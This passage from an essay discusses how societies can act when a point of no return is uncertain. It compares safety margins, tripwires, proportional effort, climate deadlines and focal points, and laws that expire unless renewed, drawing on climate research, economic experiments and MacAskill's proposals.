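When the point is unknown, people can set a limit at the cautious end of the range where it might lie. In 2009, scientists led by Johan Rockström recommended keeping carbon dioxide below 350 parts per million because the threshold for losing the polar ice sheets seemed to lie between 350 and 550. Such a limit protects people wherever the true threshold lies, if the range is right. But it can be so cautious that people have already passed it. The concentration was about 400 by the time Barrett and Dannenberg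 wrote.

A safety margin can also cost more than people will pay. When the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, complete safety required every player to buy all 20 of their chips. Each would have spent €11 and finished with €30, compared with €16 if nobody bought any, but only two players in 100 bought all their chips.

A tripwire is an advance agreement to take a certain action if a measurement reaches a certain level, which postpones the burden of acting until then. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests such "if... then" rules for space, such as restrictions that take effect once the space economy has grown to 1% of the size of Earth's. It may be easier to agree on a rule like this while nobody knows who will have to obey it.

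The main danger is that the tripwire goes off too late. In the version of the one-percent decline where a poorer civilization recovers more slowly, reform has to begin by year 84. A tripwire at half the original capacity goes off in year 69. If officials then need five years to compile the figures and another 15 to pass laws and train staff, reform begins in year 89, five years too late. With the same delays, a tripwire at 60% would start reform in year 71. Officials can also manipulate the measurement. For example, a ministry that must spend more when the country has too few engineers can lower the standard for who counts as an engineer.

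A tripwire also needs a response that would make sense only after it is triggered. Kopp and colleagues observe that, apart from various kinds of geoengineering, nobody has identified such a response for most climate tipping points. Cutting emissions faster doesn't qualify, because it is worth doing whether or not a tripwire is triggered.

That observation supports acting in proportion to each loss. Kopp and colleagues stress that "every fraction of a degree" of warming matters, and a government could similarly assign a value to every percentage point of recovery probability. This resembles the earlier proposal to count lost expected value.

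This approach requires estimating how much each measure changes the chance of recovery, and those estimates may be no better than a guess at the threshold. Steady effort can also fall short if there is a sharp threshold, as it did for the groups that bought 77 chips. And the rule doesn't stop people from leaving the effort to others. Even with no threshold, groups bought only about half of the 100 chips that would have been best for them.

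Proportional effort seems the best default for a smooth decline, which has no sharp threshold to cross. A safety margin is worth the extra effort when there is good evidence of such a threshold. A tripwire makes most sense for drastic measures that would be wasteful or harmful if taken too soon.

### Deadlines and focal points

A date is easier to grasp than a falling probability, so campaigners often announce one. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate. In headlines, the earlier date became a 12-year deadline for avoiding catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how this happened. Negotiators had expressed "dangerous" warming as a temperature, scientists converted the temperature into a carbon dioxide budget,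 and others converted the budget into the time left. The deadline came from these conversions, and no one had found an abrupt threshold in 2030.

Asayama and colleagues warn that politicians may extend a deadline instead of meeting it. They can decide that exceeding 1.5°C doesn't count if temperatures later fall, or use solar geoengineering, which cools the planet without reducing emissions. Only large-scale removal of carbon dioxide can then make up for the delay. Talk of an emergency may also help governments justify authoritarian measures, and a policy that meets the temperature target may still be unfair or unsustainable.

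If a predicted date for the point of no return passes without a visible disaster, people may stop believing the next warning. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) looked back at a *Nature* essay that had given the world "three years to safeguard our climate". The three years had just ended, and governments still had to decide what to do next.

Kopp and colleagues similarly argue against talking about tipping points. They found that people often refer to "the 1.5°C tipping point", although 1.5°C is a negotiated target and not a known physical threshold. An exact threshold may not exist. In some climate models, runs with identical emissions differ in whether the Atlantic circulation collapses.

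They also suspect that the phrase encourages fatalism, but the evidence for this is thin. In one experiment they cite, people who read about tipping points felt no less able to control climate change than people who read about steady change. The climate scientist Tim Lenton replied in Grist that tipping points are real and that, in his experience, the idea helps people understand the risks.

Even a somewhat arbitrary line can be useful. Jaeger and Jaeger (2010), in *Three views of two degrees*, found that the 2°C limit grew out of a marginal remark in an early paper on climate policy. They argue that it works best as a focal point, a solution people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Countries can benefit from a shared limit without believing that disaster begins just beyond it, just as drivers benefit from all keeping to the left. Kopp and colleagues accept that precise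 targets can be valuable milestones. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding an intermediate target made groups slightly more likely to reach the final one.

But agreeing on a line isn't enough when people gain by ignoring it. The groups whose threshold lay between 140 and 160 could propose the obvious target, 160, to each other, and all of them still failed. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that where the threat of crossing a natural threshold is too vague, people have to create a threat of their own. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which enforces its rules with trade restrictions. Penalties like these can enforce an arbitrary limit as well as a real threshold.

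The case against deadlines is therefore strongest when a government presents a date as the actual point of no return. In the earlier example where the required chance of success was 90%, people told that year 41 was their last chance might give up in year 42, even though reform would probably still work. If the government had instead promised to begin by year 41, missing the date would break that promise and be a reason to begin at once.

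### Commitments that expire

People who don't know where the point of no return lies can also try to make fewer of their choices permanent. MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions expire after a fixed period, perhaps 20 years, unless reauthorized. He thinks this especially suits issues that nobody yet knows enough to decide well, such as the rights of AI systems or the ownership of resources in space.

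The idea of making laws and agreements temporary is old. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He also acknowledges that rivals may spend enormous resources competing for influence when an agreement comes up for renewal.

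A more serious problem is that good protections expire too. Under Jefferson's rule, the US Bill of Rights, ratified in 1791, would have needed renewal 12 times by now. With a 90% chance of renewal each time, it would have had only a 28% chance of surviving. A bad law with a 50% chance each time would have had about a one in 4,000 chance. Expiry dates remove bad laws more reliably than good ones, but some lapses do much more lasting damage than others. If a seed bank's funding lapses and its seeds die, a later parliament can't bring them back the way it could a lapsed tax.

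It would be safer to decide whether a law continues or expires by default according to which mistake would be harder to undo. Laws that protect the means of recovery, such as archives, seed banks and an engineering college, could continue unless two successive parliaments voted to end them. Emergency powers could expire unless parliament renewed them. But a deadlocked parliament would then leave a useless college open and might let a useful emergency power expire.

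Neither default works if one group controls the vote. A ruler could describe emergency powers as a protection, or use each term to secure the next renewal, as in MacAskill's account of escape velocity. An expiry date keeps the choice open only if those voting on renewal are still free to refuse it.
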